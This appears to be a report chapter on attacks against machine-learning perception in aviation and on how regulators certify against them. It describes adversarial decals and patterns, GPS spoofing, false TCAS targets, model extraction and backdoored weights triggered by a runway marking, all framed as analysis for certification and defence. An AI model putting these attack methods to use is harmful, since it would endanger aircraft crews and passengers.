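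Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, tested whether an attack designed for one network also works against another. Using simulated aerial images of vehicles, they designed roof decals to stop networks from outlining the vehicles, and compared them with an ordinary decal of the same size. Against the network ConvNeXt-T, a decal designed for it raised the attack's success rate by 15.2 percentage points, and one designed for a different network, Swin-T, raised it by 6.0. Against Swin-T, its own decal added 5.6 points and the ConvNeXt-T decal added 3.2. The researchers ran each attack only once, so the ratios between these gains are rough, but in both cases the decal designed for the other network achieved a substantial part of the gain.

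An attack that fools one network can also fool another, which weakens the case for redundancy. If an applicant installed two different runway-detection networks trained on the same images, one pattern could fool both. To argue that the networks are unlikely to fail together, the applicant would need evidence that they fail independently under deliberate attacks as well as chance errors.

An attack on a network may fail only because the tester searched badly. In the same experiments, the first attack on Swin-T did no better than the ordinary decal, so the network looked almost immune. Shrestha and colleagues then found that their search had not converged. After they corrected it, the attack's success rate rose from 0.5 to 5.9 per cent.

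### Digital attacks on runway images

Li and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the runway example. They used LARD, a public collection of views of runways from an approaching aircraft, and trained a network to estimate six quantities, including the distance to the runway and the aircraft's pitch and roll. They tested it on 2,221 synthetic images and 103 real ones, then altered each image with seven attack methods.

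Their network had learned from attacked images as well as clean ones, a defence known as adversarial training. Attacks raised its average error from 19.5 to 21.4 per cent on synthetic images and from 26.3 to 29.0 per cent on real ones. Other detectors lost considerably more accuracy.

The small increase is encouraging, but the researchers trained and tested the network with the same attack methods. An attacker who designed a new method against the finished network might do better. The network's error on clean photographs also suggests that it would be far from ready to guide an aircraft even if nobody attacked it.

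An attacker needs control of the camera, the computer or the connection between them to alter individual pixels after the camera has taken a picture. Someone with that control could simply replace the picture with an old recording, so subtle changes would help mainly to avoid detection by people or software checking the images. An attacker outside the aircraft has to change the scene in front of the camera.

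### Printed patterns

An attacker can use a printed pattern without access to the aircraft, by putting it somewhere the aircraft's camera will see. The pattern has to keep working after printing, in sunshine and shade, and from different distances and angles. Attackers therefore search for a pattern that produces a large average error across many simulated views, which is harder than causing an error in a single view.

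*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) compares digital and printed versions of patterns meant to hide cars from an overhead detector. The attacker knew the whole network. With the patterns added to images digitally, one on the car's roof reduced the detector's confidence by 73 per cent on average, and strips around the car reduced it by 86 per cent. Random patterns in the same places reduced it by 29 and 21 per cent, so part of the effect came from covering parts of the image.

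Woo and Lee give results from an earlier paper that tested printed patterns using video of real cars. From about 40 metres up, the roof pattern reduced the detector's confidence to between 20 and 34 per cent of its normal level. The strips, which had worked better digitally, reduced it to 43 per cent in one test and 75 per cent in another. From a drone at about 60 metres, the roof pattern reduced it to 21 per cent in one test but only to 75 per cent in another. The digital results therefore did not predict which pattern would work better outdoors.

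Distance and angle mattered even more in the simulations by Shrestha and colleagues. With the camera almost directly overhead, their decal succeeded in 69 per cent of cases at heights of 19 to 30 metres, but in only 4 per cent at 50 to 63 metres. Averaged over all heights, the success rate fell from 29 per cent when the camera pointed almost straight down to zero when it pointed more than 60 degrees away from vertical.

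They also printed the decal and photographed it on two die-cast model vehicles. The attack failed in all 21 pairs of photographs that matched the simulated heights. This is weak evidence that printing defeats the attack, because with 21 trials the researchers could say only that the true success rate was probably below 13.3 per cent, and their simulation had predicted 12.1 per cent. At that rate, 21 independent trials would produce no successes about one time in fifteen.

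In these experiments, the network's mistake does not affect where anything moves. *Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) describes an attack on a small camera-guided drone in which an attacker who knows the network uses a pattern to steer the drone. The researchers designed one pattern to work at several positions in the camera image. The paper also describes work by Nemcovsky and colleagues, who placed patterns in a room and in a simulation to mislead software that estimates a drone's own movement from its camera.

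### What an attack on a real approach would have to achieve

To put an airliner thirty metres off the centreline on final approach, an attacker needs a position error that persists in the same direction while the runway grows in the camera image. The aircraft covers about four kilometres in its last minute, and if the camera supplies ten images a second, the network processes 600 different images over that distance. One wrong position estimate lasts a tenth of a second, and a heavy aircraft barely moves in response.

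Fooling a network in a single image is much easier than fooling it across many. When Shrestha and colleagues designed a separate pattern for each of 24 images, they succeeded every time, even with printable colours. A single printable pattern designed for all vehicles and heights succeeded in 42 per cent of the same images. Outside the area it covered, the single pattern removed only 3 per cent of the vehicle's pixels, compared with 26 per cent for the separate printable patterns.

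The shallow view of the ground is another obstacle. A normal glide path slopes at about three degrees, so the camera sees the area around the touchdown point at 87 degrees from vertical, well beyond the angle at which the decals stopped working. A flat pattern two metres square, seen from a kilometre away by a camera with 4,000 pixels across a 60-degree view, would be about eight pixels wide and less than half a pixel high. A larger pattern would be visible from farther away, but airport staff would be more likely to notice it. The decals' designers optimised them for a view from above, so their failure at shallow angles does not prove that every pattern would fail.

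The aircraft's movement complicates the attack further. When the autopilot responds to a wrong position, the aircraft moves and the camera's view changes, which may make the pattern more or less effective. Only a test that includes the network, the autopilot and the aircraft can show the outcome. *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues, 2023) describes such a test for a small twin-engined aeroplane in a flight simulator. The researchers wrote rules for a proper landing, checked them against real flight data and used a search program to look for landings that broke them. They did not include an attacker, but a similar search could also vary a pattern on the ground. None of the experiments on cars or landing pads included an aircraft that had to follow the network's output down to a runway.

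An attacker can exploit a controller trained by reinforcement learning by falsifying the readings it acts on, such as speed and attitude. The controller takes these readings many times a second, and each of its actions affects the next reading. The attacker may do the most harm over a whole flight by waiting, then interfering briefly when the aircraft has least room to recover. Small false readings can also gradually push the aircraft into a situation that the controller's simulated training never included. To falsify readings, the attacker needs access to the sensors, their signals or the aircraft's internal data network.

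Other sensors can expose a false runway position. The previous section's example accepted the camera's position if the network's reported confidence was high and either satellite navigation or the airport's radio beam agreed. That check would stop an attacker who misled only the camera, but not one who also misled satellite navigation in the same direction, even if the radio beam disagreed. Requiring only one of the two to agree lets the system cope with a broken receiver, but it makes this attack easier than requiring both would.

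### False satellite-navigation signals

Interference with satellite navigation is already a routine problem for airlines. Jamming drowns out the satellites' weak signals, while spoofing imitates them so that the receiver calculates a wrong position or time. Neither requires access to the aircraft, and both affect conventional avionics as much as they would affect learned software.

IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, recorded 28.1 losses of GPS signal per 1,000 flights in 2021 and 56.1 in 2024. The provisional figure for 2025 is 57.1, or about one loss for every 18 flights, and may rise as late reports arrive. These are losses of signal rather than confirmed attacks. IATA warns that interference can degrade an aircraft's communications and surveillance equipment as well as its navigation.

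Spoofing is growing faster than jamming. Reports of jamming were 67 per cent higher in 2025 than in 2023, and reports of spoofing were 193 per cent higher, according to Creamer Media's *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation*. IATA had earlier announced that spoofing rose 500 per cent between 2023 and 2024, as Nigerian NewsDirect (2025) reported. If both figures came from the same count, spoofing would have halved in 2025, so IATA probably changed its data or method. In India, airlines reported 1,951 cases of interference between November 2023 and November 2025, according to GPS World's *IATA sounds alarm over rising GNSS interference*. The Indian authorities had only just made such reports compulsory, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

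Satellite navigation is a weaker check on the runway network than it appears. It is missing on one flight in 18, and may be missing on most flights in regions with heavy interference, so it does little to help meet a target of one in a billion. Some smaller airports also have no radio beam. These airports have the most to gain from a camera-based landing system, but jamming could leave that system with nothing to check its output against.

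### False aircraft in collision-avoidance systems

A collision-avoidance network such as ACAS Xu takes in a few numbers, including the distance and direction of another aircraft, instead of an image. An attacker may only need to send a plausible report of an aircraft that does not exist, without making the change to the input invisible. This already works against conventional equipment.

Today's airliners carry the Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and calculates their height and distance from the replies. If a collision seems likely, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend that pilots must follow at once, even if a controller has told them otherwise. TCAS cannot check who sent a reply. Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues (2024), in *On a Collision Course*, used false signals to make aircraft appear on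 a TCAS display and trigger advisories under controlled conditions.

In January 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA published *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, a warning based on that work. It describes two weaknesses. One lets an attacker make false aircraft appear, and CISA knew of no remedy for it. The other lets an attacker switch off resolution advisories on aircraft with older transponders, but owners can prevent this by upgrading them. CISA had no reports of real attacks and considered them unlikely outside a laboratory.

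On 1 March 2025, aircraft approaching Washington National Airport received false collision alerts over three hours. Longo, Ratto and colleagues (2026), in *Unknown Target*, reconstructed the events from radio recordings and the aircraft's own broadcasts. Eight aircraft received resolution advisories to descend, and three abandoned their approaches. The equipment reported an intruder at a constant height, usually a few hundred metres away, but no pilot saw it and it did not appear on the controllers' radar. OPSGROUP's *DC False Alerts* reports that all the crews followed their procedures and that no aircraft came too close to another.

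The researchers argue that the pattern is consistent with a deliberate attack in which a transmitter on the ground sent false replies. In a shielded laboratory enclosure, they made a false aircraft appear 1.9 kilometres closer than their transmitter, which would have been enough to produce similar alerts.

American officials gave a different explanation. In a letter published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), two members of Congress wrote that the FAA had analysed the radio spectrum and traced the alerts to a Secret Service system for stopping drones. They counted ten resolution advisories. Senator Ted Cruz attributed the alerts to Secret Service and Navy tests in the frequency band that TCAS uses, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Republicans Raise Concerns Over Aviation Safety Breakdowns*. The Secret Service denied involvement, according to Flying's *Secret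 Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*.

These accounts differ more on intent than on physics. Longo and colleagues acknowledge that the transmitter could have been a counter-drone system. The FAA's measurements are better evidence of the source than a reconstruction from public data, so the events probably were not a hostile attack. The events still show that an outside signal can make several airliners manoeuvre near a busy airport, which CISA had considered unlikely.

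A better algorithm would still have this weakness if it relied on the same replies. Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues simulated attacks on ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, using its standard code, which is not a neural network. The attacker triggered an alert in 44 per cent of cases, and the aircraft deviated from its height by 590 feet (180 metres) on average. At lower altitudes the success rate was 79 per cent. A learned system that received the same false reports could respond as designed and still send the aircraft on an unnecessary manoeuvre.

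### Repeated queries and stolen copies

An attacker who doesn't have a network's weights can use an oracle attack, which involves submitting an input, recording the output, changing the input slightly and trying again. This method can estimate the gradient, but it is slow. Changing one pixel at a time in a million-pixel image takes a million queries for a single gradient, or nearly 28 hours at ten images a second. Attackers can save time by changing many pixels at once and accepting a rougher estimate.

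Attackers can also train a substitute network on the recorded outputs, a technique called model extraction. They can quickly calculate the substitute's gradients and use them to design a pattern that may also fool the original, an effect called transfer. The substitute does not need to match the original everywhere for this to work.

In an extraction attack, the attacker tries to copy a network by sending it many images and recording its outputs. This would require a spare unit, a maintenance test bench, a training simulator or demonstration software that contains the same network, because a stranger cannot send thousands of images to an airliner's computer in flight. The queries do not affect any aircraft, but the attacker can use the copy to prepare a later attack that alters the scene in front of the camera. A more accurate copy makes that attack more likely to succeed. Outputs with an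 exact position and a confidence value reveal more per query than "runway found" alone. The Aerospace Industries Association listed extraction among the threats that industry guidance did not address.

### The installed model file

An attacker who can read the file containing the weights can calculate gradients from it without querying the model, and one who can also change the file has much more power. Possible routes to the file include the developer's computers, the server that distributes updates and the equipment that mechanics use to load software.

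An attacker with write access could make the network useless, but the crew or the aircraft's own checks would soon notice. A more careful attacker could alter the weights so that the network performed normally except when a particular marking appeared beside the runway. The program that runs the network would not change, so the code reviews and coverage tests described in the previous section would give the same results. An update could carry the change to a whole fleet.

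The attacker might also prevent the aircraft from using the network, without changing its weights. The Aerospace Industries Association calls this "model bypassing". The effect of the attack depends on whether the system warns the crew promptly or silently keeps using an old runway position.

Developers can protect the file containing the network's weights with a digital signature, a cryptographic code that the aircraft checks before it accepts an update. The check detects changes made to the weights after signing, but not a backdoor that the network learned earlier from poisoned data.

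## How aircraft are certified against deliberate attack

An applicant who relies on a security measure, such as a digital signature on the runway network's weights, has to show which attacks it stops, what harm those attacks could do, and why the measure will hold against someone trying to defeat it. Authorities call this work airworthiness security and treat it as an addition to the safety assessment.

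In Europe, the requirement is CS 25.1319, which EASA added to its specifications for large aeroplanes in July 2020. According to the text quoted in DMD Solutions' *Cybersecurity Requirements for Airborne Systems*, manufacturers must protect equipment, systems and networks from "intentional unauthorised electronic interactions" that may harm the aeroplane's safety. They must identify, assess and, where necessary, mitigate the security risks, and give airlines the instructions needed to maintain the protection.

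The American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, have written three joint standards for protecting aircraft against deliberate attack. DO-326A (ED-202A in Europe) sets out what an applicant must do, DO-356A (ED-203A) offers methods for doing it, and DO-355 (ED-204) covers security after delivery. In *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020), EASA accepts all three as a means of compliance, though an applicant may propose another.

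### What counts as an attack

The process applies only to an intentional unauthorised electronic interaction, or IUEI. The FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024), a proposed American rule, takes its definition from RTCA's glossary. An IUEI has four elements:

- It is "a circumstance or event with the potential to affect the aircraft".
- It is "due to human action".
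- It results from "unauthorized access, use, disclosure, denial, disruption, modification, or destruction".
- The things accessed, used or changed are "information and/or aircraft system interfaces".

The FAA adds that the definition covers malware and the effects of external systems, but not physical attacks such as electromagnetic jamming. The definition's wording varies slightly between documents. RTCA's *Airworthiness Security Methods and Considerations* (DO-356A, 2018) also includes forged data, while EUROCAE's *Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (ED-202A, 2014) restricts the definition to electronic information and electronic interfaces.

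If malware on a maintenance laptop altered the network's weights during an update, that would clearly fall within the definition. The FAA names both maintenance laptops and software loaded in the field as possible sources of vulnerability.

Spoofing a navigation signal probably falls within it too, because the receiver accepts forged data and the FAA's list of sources includes GPS data. Jamming falls outside it, although both attacks use a radio transmitter. Some attacks are harder to classify, such as recording genuine satellite signals and rebroadcasting them a moment later. The attacker forges no message, but the delay gives the receiver a wrong position.

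EASA describes an IUEI as deliberate electronic activity without proper authorisation. EU-LAC APP's training slides, *Cybersecurity in Aviation and ATM insights*, point out that "unauthorised" does not mean "unlawful", so a government transmitter could cause an IUEI while operating legally. EASA's description also does not specify whether the transmission or the interference must be deliberate. If a counter-drone system caused the false collision alerts near Washington in 2025, its operators meant to transmit but probably did not mean to disturb airliners.

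Because jamming is excluded, it is left to other parts of the aviation system, including the FAA's management of the airspace. *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a September report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the FAA had not completed its risk assessments for jamming and spoofing and could not monitor all such threats in real time.

It is unclear whether the standards cover a pattern painted beside a runway. They might, because a person acts on purpose, the camera is an interface to an aircraft system, and the pattern feeds that system misleading information. But paint isn't electronic, the attacker never gains access to a computer, and the camera photographs the scene correctly. The standards also exclude physical attacks, although the FAA's examples of physical sabotage, contaminated fuel and cut wires, are very different from a painted pattern. Exclusion is the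 more natural reading because ED-202A is restricted to electronic information.

Under that reading, an applicant could argue that neither process requires an analysis of the pattern, since the FAA's system-safety guidance also excludes sabotage. An authority would be unlikely to accept this for a camera that guides an airliner to the ground, and would probably have to close the gap with a condition written for the project.

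### From an attack path to a security measure

The security counterpart of a failure condition is a threat condition, which is the effect on the aircraft of a successful attack. Analysts grade it on the same scale of severity. AMC 20-42 sets out the risk assessment as a series of steps, which would apply to the runway network roughly as follows:

1. Describe the security environment, including assumptions about people and organisations outside the aircraft. One assumption might be that only authorised mechanics can use the loading equipment.
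2. List the assets that need protection, such as the weights, the program that runs them and the link from the camera.
3. Trace the paths by which an attacker could reach each asset.
4. Work out the effect on safety. A false position just before touchdown in fog could be catastrophic, while a loss of guidance higher up, with a warning, might be major.
5. Judge how serious the threat remains with the existing protection in place.
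6. Decide whether the combination of severity and difficulty of attack is acceptable. If it isn't, add a measure, check that it works and assess the risk again.

In the last step, whether a threat condition is acceptable depends on the aircraft. EASA notes that one with a major effect might be unacceptable on a large aeroplane but acceptable on a large helicopter.

The security assessment depends heavily on the assumptions made in the first step. Under ED-202A, airworthiness security does not directly control systems outside the aircraft, so the applicant documents what it assumes about them. A manufacturer might assume that airports keep strangers away from the runway's edge, but it could not enforce this at hundreds of airports.

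CS 25.1319 also requires applicants to consider systems both separately and in relation to one another, because an attack can spread between them. For example, the airworthiness rules require protection for a payment terminal in the cabin if an attacker could use it to reach equipment that affects safety, but not if the attacker could only steal card numbers.

GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (July 2026) describes how the FAA checks an aircraft's protections against deliberate attack. FAA engineers review the aircraft's architecture and the applicant's risk assessment, and the applicant must address the risks to the agency's satisfaction. The applicant then tests the protections on a prototype aircraft, following FAA-approved plans.

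### Security assurance levels

A security measure can contain mistakes like any other software, so the standards use security assurance levels (SALs) as a counterpart to design assurance levels. According to the Aerospace Industries Association, a SAL governs the work done to minimise vulnerabilities, whether accidental or deliberate. SAL 3 applies to the more severe threat conditions.

The same piece of equipment can have a high SAL and a low DAL. Suppose a gateway in the cabin entertainment system is all that separates passengers' devices from the network carrying flight data. If the gateway stops working, passengers lose their films, but an attacker who gets through it could endanger the aircraft. Developers would normally build entertainment equipment with far less rigour than the gateway's security role demands.

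The FAA said at a joint RTCA and EUROCAE meeting on 26 September 2025 that the applicant should describe how the design prevents an attacker from bypassing the security control, keeps the equipment isolated and stops an attack from spreading, according to the minutes (RTCA, 2025). It warned that this might require a separate issue paper and said it was open to other methods. The question could easily arise for the runway network if low-level maintenance equipment checked the signature on the network's weights.

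### Refutation

Ordinary tests check that a security measure meets its requirements, for example that the aircraft rejects a weights file with an invalid signature. Refutation means trying to defeat the measure. A tester might send damaged files until the loading program crashes, look for a way round the signature check, or install an old version that has a valid signature and a known flaw. AMC 20-42 calls for testing "from the perspective of a potential adversary" when necessary, in addition to analysis, inspections, reviews and robustness tests, though it does not use the word "refutation".

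Unlike structural coverage, refutation has no point at which testers can call it complete. If they fail to break a measure in three weeks, the measure may be strong, or they may have missed its weakness. This is harder to judge for a neural network because the set of possible images is so large. In the decal experiments described earlier, one network looked almost immune until the researchers corrected their search.

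Refutation does not yet have its own standard. At another joint meeting, on 4 September 2025, participants discussed whether the security committee should take on the work, according to RTCA (2025). One suggestion was to add an appendix on refutation to the next edition of DO-356. Siobvan Nyikos of Boeing asked who would be responsible for a standard and proposed taking the question to a separate FAA rulemaking committee, which could look for an owner and weigh the costs and benefits. That committee's recommendations are due in December 2026.

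### Why attacker effort replaces a failure rate

EASA's guidance treats security risk as a combination of severity and the difficulty of attack, and sets no limit per flight hour. Analysts can judge difficulty by asking how much time, skill, equipment and inside knowledge an attacker would need. They also consider exposure, meaning who can reach the target and how often.

These factors differ between two attacks on the runway network. Installing false weights would take a lot of effort, and few people have the opportunity, because an attacker would need the developer's signing key and access to the loading process. Many more people could put a printed sheet in a field near an airport, but it would be hard to design a pattern that misled the network for long enough to move the aircraft.

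Estimating a failure rate would require a history of attacks, and GAO knew of no reported successful cyberattack on avionics as of July 2026. That record does not show how much effort a first success would take. Successes also would not arrive at a steady rate, because once an attacker has found a flaw in one aircraft's software, the same method may work on every aircraft with that flaw.

Engineers also cannot multiply the strengths of two security measures the way they multiply the failure rates of two independent parts. Someone who steals one administrator's password might get both the weights file and the key that signs it.

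The FAA's proposal asks applicants to assess the "likelihood of exploitation", which need not mean a numerical rate. An assessor can reasonably call an attack unlikely as long as it still requires rare equipment and months of access.

### Why the evidence ages

A laboratory that measures a memory chip's failure rate can expect the figure to stay roughly valid for years, but an estimate of attacker effort depends on what attackers know and which tools they have. If someone published a program for designing patterns that mislead runway detectors, an attack that had required months of expert work might take an afternoon, even though the aircraft, its software and its test results had not changed.

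The same applies to flaws in conventional software. If AI tools make these flaws faster to find, earlier estimates of the effort an attacker needs will be too high. Avionics suppliers usually keep their source code secret, which makes flaws harder to find, but an attacker who obtained the code or a spare unit would have less difficulty.

A website operator can often fix such a flaw within hours, but a known flaw stays in an aircraft until the manufacturer has analysed the effect of the change, tested it and obtained approval, and the airline has installed it across its fleet.

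EASA therefore requires work after certification. The applicant should assess threats that earlier assessments did not foresee, and notify operators and the authority if one creates an unacceptable risk. Airlines should report security incidents to the designer. GAO explains that in the United States, an airline must run an aircraft network security program if the aircraft's special conditions rely on the airline to help control a risk. The program covers access to networks and software, incident detection, and recovery.

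For a fleet that flies for three decades, this means committing to repeat part of the security assessment many times. The runway network would need people who follow both ordinary software flaws and research on attacks against neural networks.

### The state of the rules in 2026

The FAA still has no general rule equivalent to CS 25.1319. Since the Boeing 787 programme, it has instead issued special conditions, which are rules that each apply to one design. It issued 68 on cybersecurity from 2013 to 2022 and estimates that each took about 170 hours of staff time, or some 11,600 hours in all.

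In August 2024 the FAA proposed a permanent rule, 25.1319, with matching rules for engines and propellers. Its expected completion date has slipped repeatedly. The Aerospace Industries Association expected formal rules in 2024, and in September 2025 the FAA told the standards committee it was on track for March 2026. On 1 June 2026, Chemical Facility Security News' *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026) reported that the FAA had not yet sent the final rule to the White House budget office for approval. In July, GAO still described the rule as a proposal.

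The proposal mostly writes existing practice into law, which reduces the effect of the delay. The FAA already accepts the RTCA standards as a way to meet its special conditions. It published another set of these conditions on the day of that June report, for a Honeywell modification to the Boeing 757-200. The proposed American rule covers only large aeroplanes, their engines and their propellers, while EASA also added security provisions for small aeroplanes and helicopters. The FAA considers its existing general rules sufficient for those aircraft.

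EUROCAE's *Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2024), or ED-202B, replaced ED-202A in October 2024. It gives better guidance, including a new questionnaire, on judging whether a change to an aircraft affects security. This would be useful when a developer retrains a neural network, since each new set of weights is a change. In September 2025, EASA was updating AMC 20-42 to recognise ED-202B, but Papageorgiou (2026), in *ER-042 "Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards" published*, still listed ED-202A as the recognised version in July 2026.

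The methods in DO-356A will take longer to replace. The committee first planned a limited change, then decided in September 2025 on a full revision, with publication planned for March 2029. DO-356A, which dates from June 2018, would by then be nearly eleven years old. The revision was on the committee's agenda for June 2026 (RTCA, 2026). Meanwhile, Papageorgiou reports that a new document, ER-042, covers common questions about applying the current edition.

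### European rules for the organisations

The rules described so far cover the aircraft, but an attacker could poison the AI's training data without touching an aircraft, by altering images on a developer's server years before the first flight. Europe's Part-IS rules cover the security of the organisations involved.

Two regulations establish Part-IS. Regulation 2022/1645 covers design and production organisations and airports, and Regulation 2023/203 covers airlines, maintenance companies and training organisations, among others. EASA has since added requirements for ground-handling companies to its consolidated rules. Organisations have to assess and treat information-security risks that could affect aviation safety, and run an internal reporting scheme. EASA's *AMC & GM to Part-IS.I.OR* (2023) provides guidance on this.

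No single organisation sees the whole chain from the training images to the aircraft. Under EASA's approach, each organisation assesses its own risks and tells the next one in the chain about any it cannot deal with. For example, if the developer of the runway network cannot check who labelled some of its images, it should tell the aircraft manufacturer.

At the September 2025 meeting, Delta Air Lines gave a presentation on the devices that load data into aircraft. According to the minutes, security requirements cover the transfer from supplier to airline well but leave a gap in the transfer from airline to aircraft. An attacker who failed to alter the weights at the developer could try again during that transfer.

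Compliance with Part-IS also shows only that an organisation manages its risks. An auditor could confirm that the developer restricts access to its images and investigates intrusions, but this would not show that images it bought were free of backdoor triggers when they arrived.

### The missing standard for attacks on machine learning

In February 2024 the Aerospace Industries Association warned in a paper that the standards then being written for machine learning in aviation covered unintentional errors but not deliberate attacks. Cybersecurity specialists at GE Aerospace and Boeing led the committee that produced the paper.

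The association accepted that DO-326A and DO-356A could help secure the program that runs a network on the aircraft, but considered them insufficient for the aircraft as a whole, because an attacker could interfere with the training data or the computers used for training. It asked the joint SAE and EUROCAE committee to include protection against such attacks in the first issue of its machine-learning standard. Otherwise, it argued, applicants might be unable to show that their systems were secure, and authorities could not certify them.

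The committee has since started a separate report, *Assessment of Information Security concerns for the development of AI-based Systems in Aviation*. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* lists it as an unnumbered draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The report had not appeared by early December, and the committee was due to meet on the 7th.

Publication would not by itself give applicants a method of certification. At the meeting of 4 September 2025, the FAA said that official guidance on means of compliance needed consensus standards and that reports of this kind were not enough. The committee, or the group revising DO-356A, would still have to turn the concerns into requirements that applicants could meet. EASA has published guidance on information security for machine learning in a concept paper, but does not yet regard that guidance as definitive.

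## What regulators propose to require of machine learning

EASA's concept paper deals with deliberate attack in only a few pages. The rest proposes how an applicant should show that a learned component does its job, from the first description of its operating conditions to the last test on the aircraft's computer. Issue 02, published in March 2024, has no legal force, but EASA already applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. The developer of the runway network could therefore have to meet the same objectives. The worked examples in Issue 02 include a visual landing guidance system that EASA studied with Daedalean.

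EASA divides the work into four parts. In the trustworthiness analysis, the applicant describes the application and assesses its safety, security and ethics. AI assurance covers how developers build and check the learned component. Human factors covers what the crew need to know and how they work with the system. Safety risk mitigation addresses the risk that remains because engineers cannot fully explain how the network works. EASA always expects a full trustworthiness analysis, but adjusts the depth of the other three parts to the software's authority and the harm it could do.

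### Levels of authority

EASA sorts the software into three levels of authority, each split in two. The runway network could fall into any of them, depending on how the aircraft uses its output.

| EASA level | Who decides and acts | Possible use of the runway network |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The software adds to what a person perceives, and the person decides and acts | It outlines the runway on a display |
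| 1B | The software helps a person choose, and the person acts | It supports a recommendation to break off the approach |
| 2A and 2B | The software can choose and carry out actions, while a person oversees it and can override it | It feeds the autopilot while the pilots watch |
| 3A | The software decides and acts, and a person safeguards it from a distance | It guides an aircraft that someone monitors from the ground |
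| 3B | The software decides and acts without supervision | It guides an aircraft that nobody monitors |

In Level 2A the software helps a person reach their own goal, while in Level 2B the two work towards a shared goal, which EASA calls human-AI teaming. EASA's more recent overview adds a Level 0 for software that gathers and analyses information without interacting directly with a user or being linked to a decision.

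These levels are separate from design assurance levels. An autopilot that follows the network in fog would count as Level 2 as long as the pilots could disconnect it. But pilots who cannot see the runway may not notice that the network has calculated the wrong position, so the ability to disconnect the autopilot gives little protection. The safety assessment must account for this, whatever the level of authority.

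### From operating conditions to training data

EASA defines learning assurance as planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in the learning process. This work should give adequate confidence that the component meets its requirements at a stated level of performance, copes with new inputs and remains robust. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements down one side and verification up the other. EASA's process adds a second V for data and training, forming a W.

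Developers first identify the part of the system that contains the trained model, which EASA calls an AI/ML constituent. It also includes the conventional items that prepare the model's input and process its output. For the landing system, the constituent might consist of the network, the program that crops each image and the program that converts the network's output into coordinates. The autopilot and other conventional equipment stay outside it, under the existing standards.

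The applicant then describes the conditions in which the system will work. The operational domain (OD) covers the whole system, and the operational design domain (ODD) covers the constituent in finer detail. The landing system's OD might include daylight and paved runways at least 30 metres wide. The ODD would specify daylight as ranges of sun height and direction, and add conditions that matter mainly to the network, such as dirt on the lens or the runway's size in the image. Objective DA-03, quoted by Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025) in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, calls for applicants to define the ODD's parameters and trace them to the OD's.

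The ODD has to give distributions as well as ranges. If one approach in twenty has the sun low and straight ahead, a data set with one such image in ten thousand covers the range but underrepresents the condition. Developers also use the ODD to decide what the constituent should do when it receives an image taken outside the stated conditions.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on EASA's newest concept paper, explains that EASA treats the two domains as a "proxy" for traceability. The post contrasts an engineer who can show which rule produced an output with one who can show only that the output arose within the declared conditions. The second engineer has much weaker evidence, because a network can place a runway thirty metres too far left on a clear day at an airport that meets every condition in the ODD.

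Data requirements follow from the ODD. Developers collect images, label the runway's position in each, and divide them into three sets: one for training, one for comparing versions of the network, and one for the final test. EASA wants these sets to be independent, but two camera images taken a tenth of a second apart are almost identical. If one goes into the training set and the other into the test set, the test will overstate how well the network handles new images. Developers could avoid this by keeping all images from the same flight, or the same airport, in one set.

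*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes two objectives, DM-08 and LM-16, that also require applicants to show that the data are representative and that verification covers all the dimensions of the operational design domain (ODD). One suggested method divides the ODD into small multidimensional boxes and checks how much of the data each box contains.

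The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of parameters. Suppose the runway network's ODD has eight parameters, including distance, height, sun direction and visibility, and engineers divide each into ten bands. That gives 10⁸ boxes, and a hundred images per box makes ten billion images. A camera taking ten images a second would need nearly 32 years of continuous approaches to collect them. Engineers can remove impossible combinations, use wider bands and generate images in a simulator, but they then have to justify each choice.

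### Generalisation, stability and robustness

Before training, the applicant describes the model's architecture (objective LM-01) and sets requirements for the training process. After training, developers measure the network's performance on the test set and check its behaviour against the requirements. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) identify the most demanding objectives. These require applicants to give numerical bounds on generalisation and show that the model is stable and robust across the whole ODD, including rare combinations of conditions at its edges.

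Generalisation means performing well on inputs that were not in the training data. A generalisation bound, which LM-04 requires, limits how much worse the network could be in service than in development. Statisticians have formulas that start from the error on the training data, but for large networks the resulting limits are often too loose to be useful. Developers can get a tighter limit from test images that played no part in training. If the network gives an unacceptable answer for a fraction E(test) of n independent images, then with confidence 1 − α:

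E(service) ≤ E(test) + √(ln(1/α) ÷ 2n)

Suppose the network misplaces the runway in 1 per cent of 10,000 test images. For 99 per cent confidence, α is 0.01 and the added margin is about 1.5 percentage points, so the error rate in service should be at most 2.5 per cent. Reducing the margin to 0.01 points would take about 230 million images. Other formulas need fewer images when errors are rare, but all of them are valid only if the images in service come from the same distribution as the test images. This condition fails if an airline flies to unusually snowy airports or an attacker deliberately manipulates the images.

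EASA asks about stability in two senses. The learning algorithm is stable if small changes to the training data produce a similar network (LM-11). The trained network is stable if small changes to its input produce only small changes in its output (LM-12), which engineers can write as:

if ‖x′ − x‖ < δ, then ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

Here x is an image, x′ is a slightly altered version, f is the network, δ is the largest change considered and ε is the largest acceptable shift in the output. For the runway network, δ might allow each pixel to change by two brightness steps, and ε might be a shift of one metre in the aircraft's calculated position. A proof of this property for every image in the ODD would cover both deliberate and accidental changes within δ. It would give little assurance against a printed pattern, which changes a few pixels by far more than two steps.

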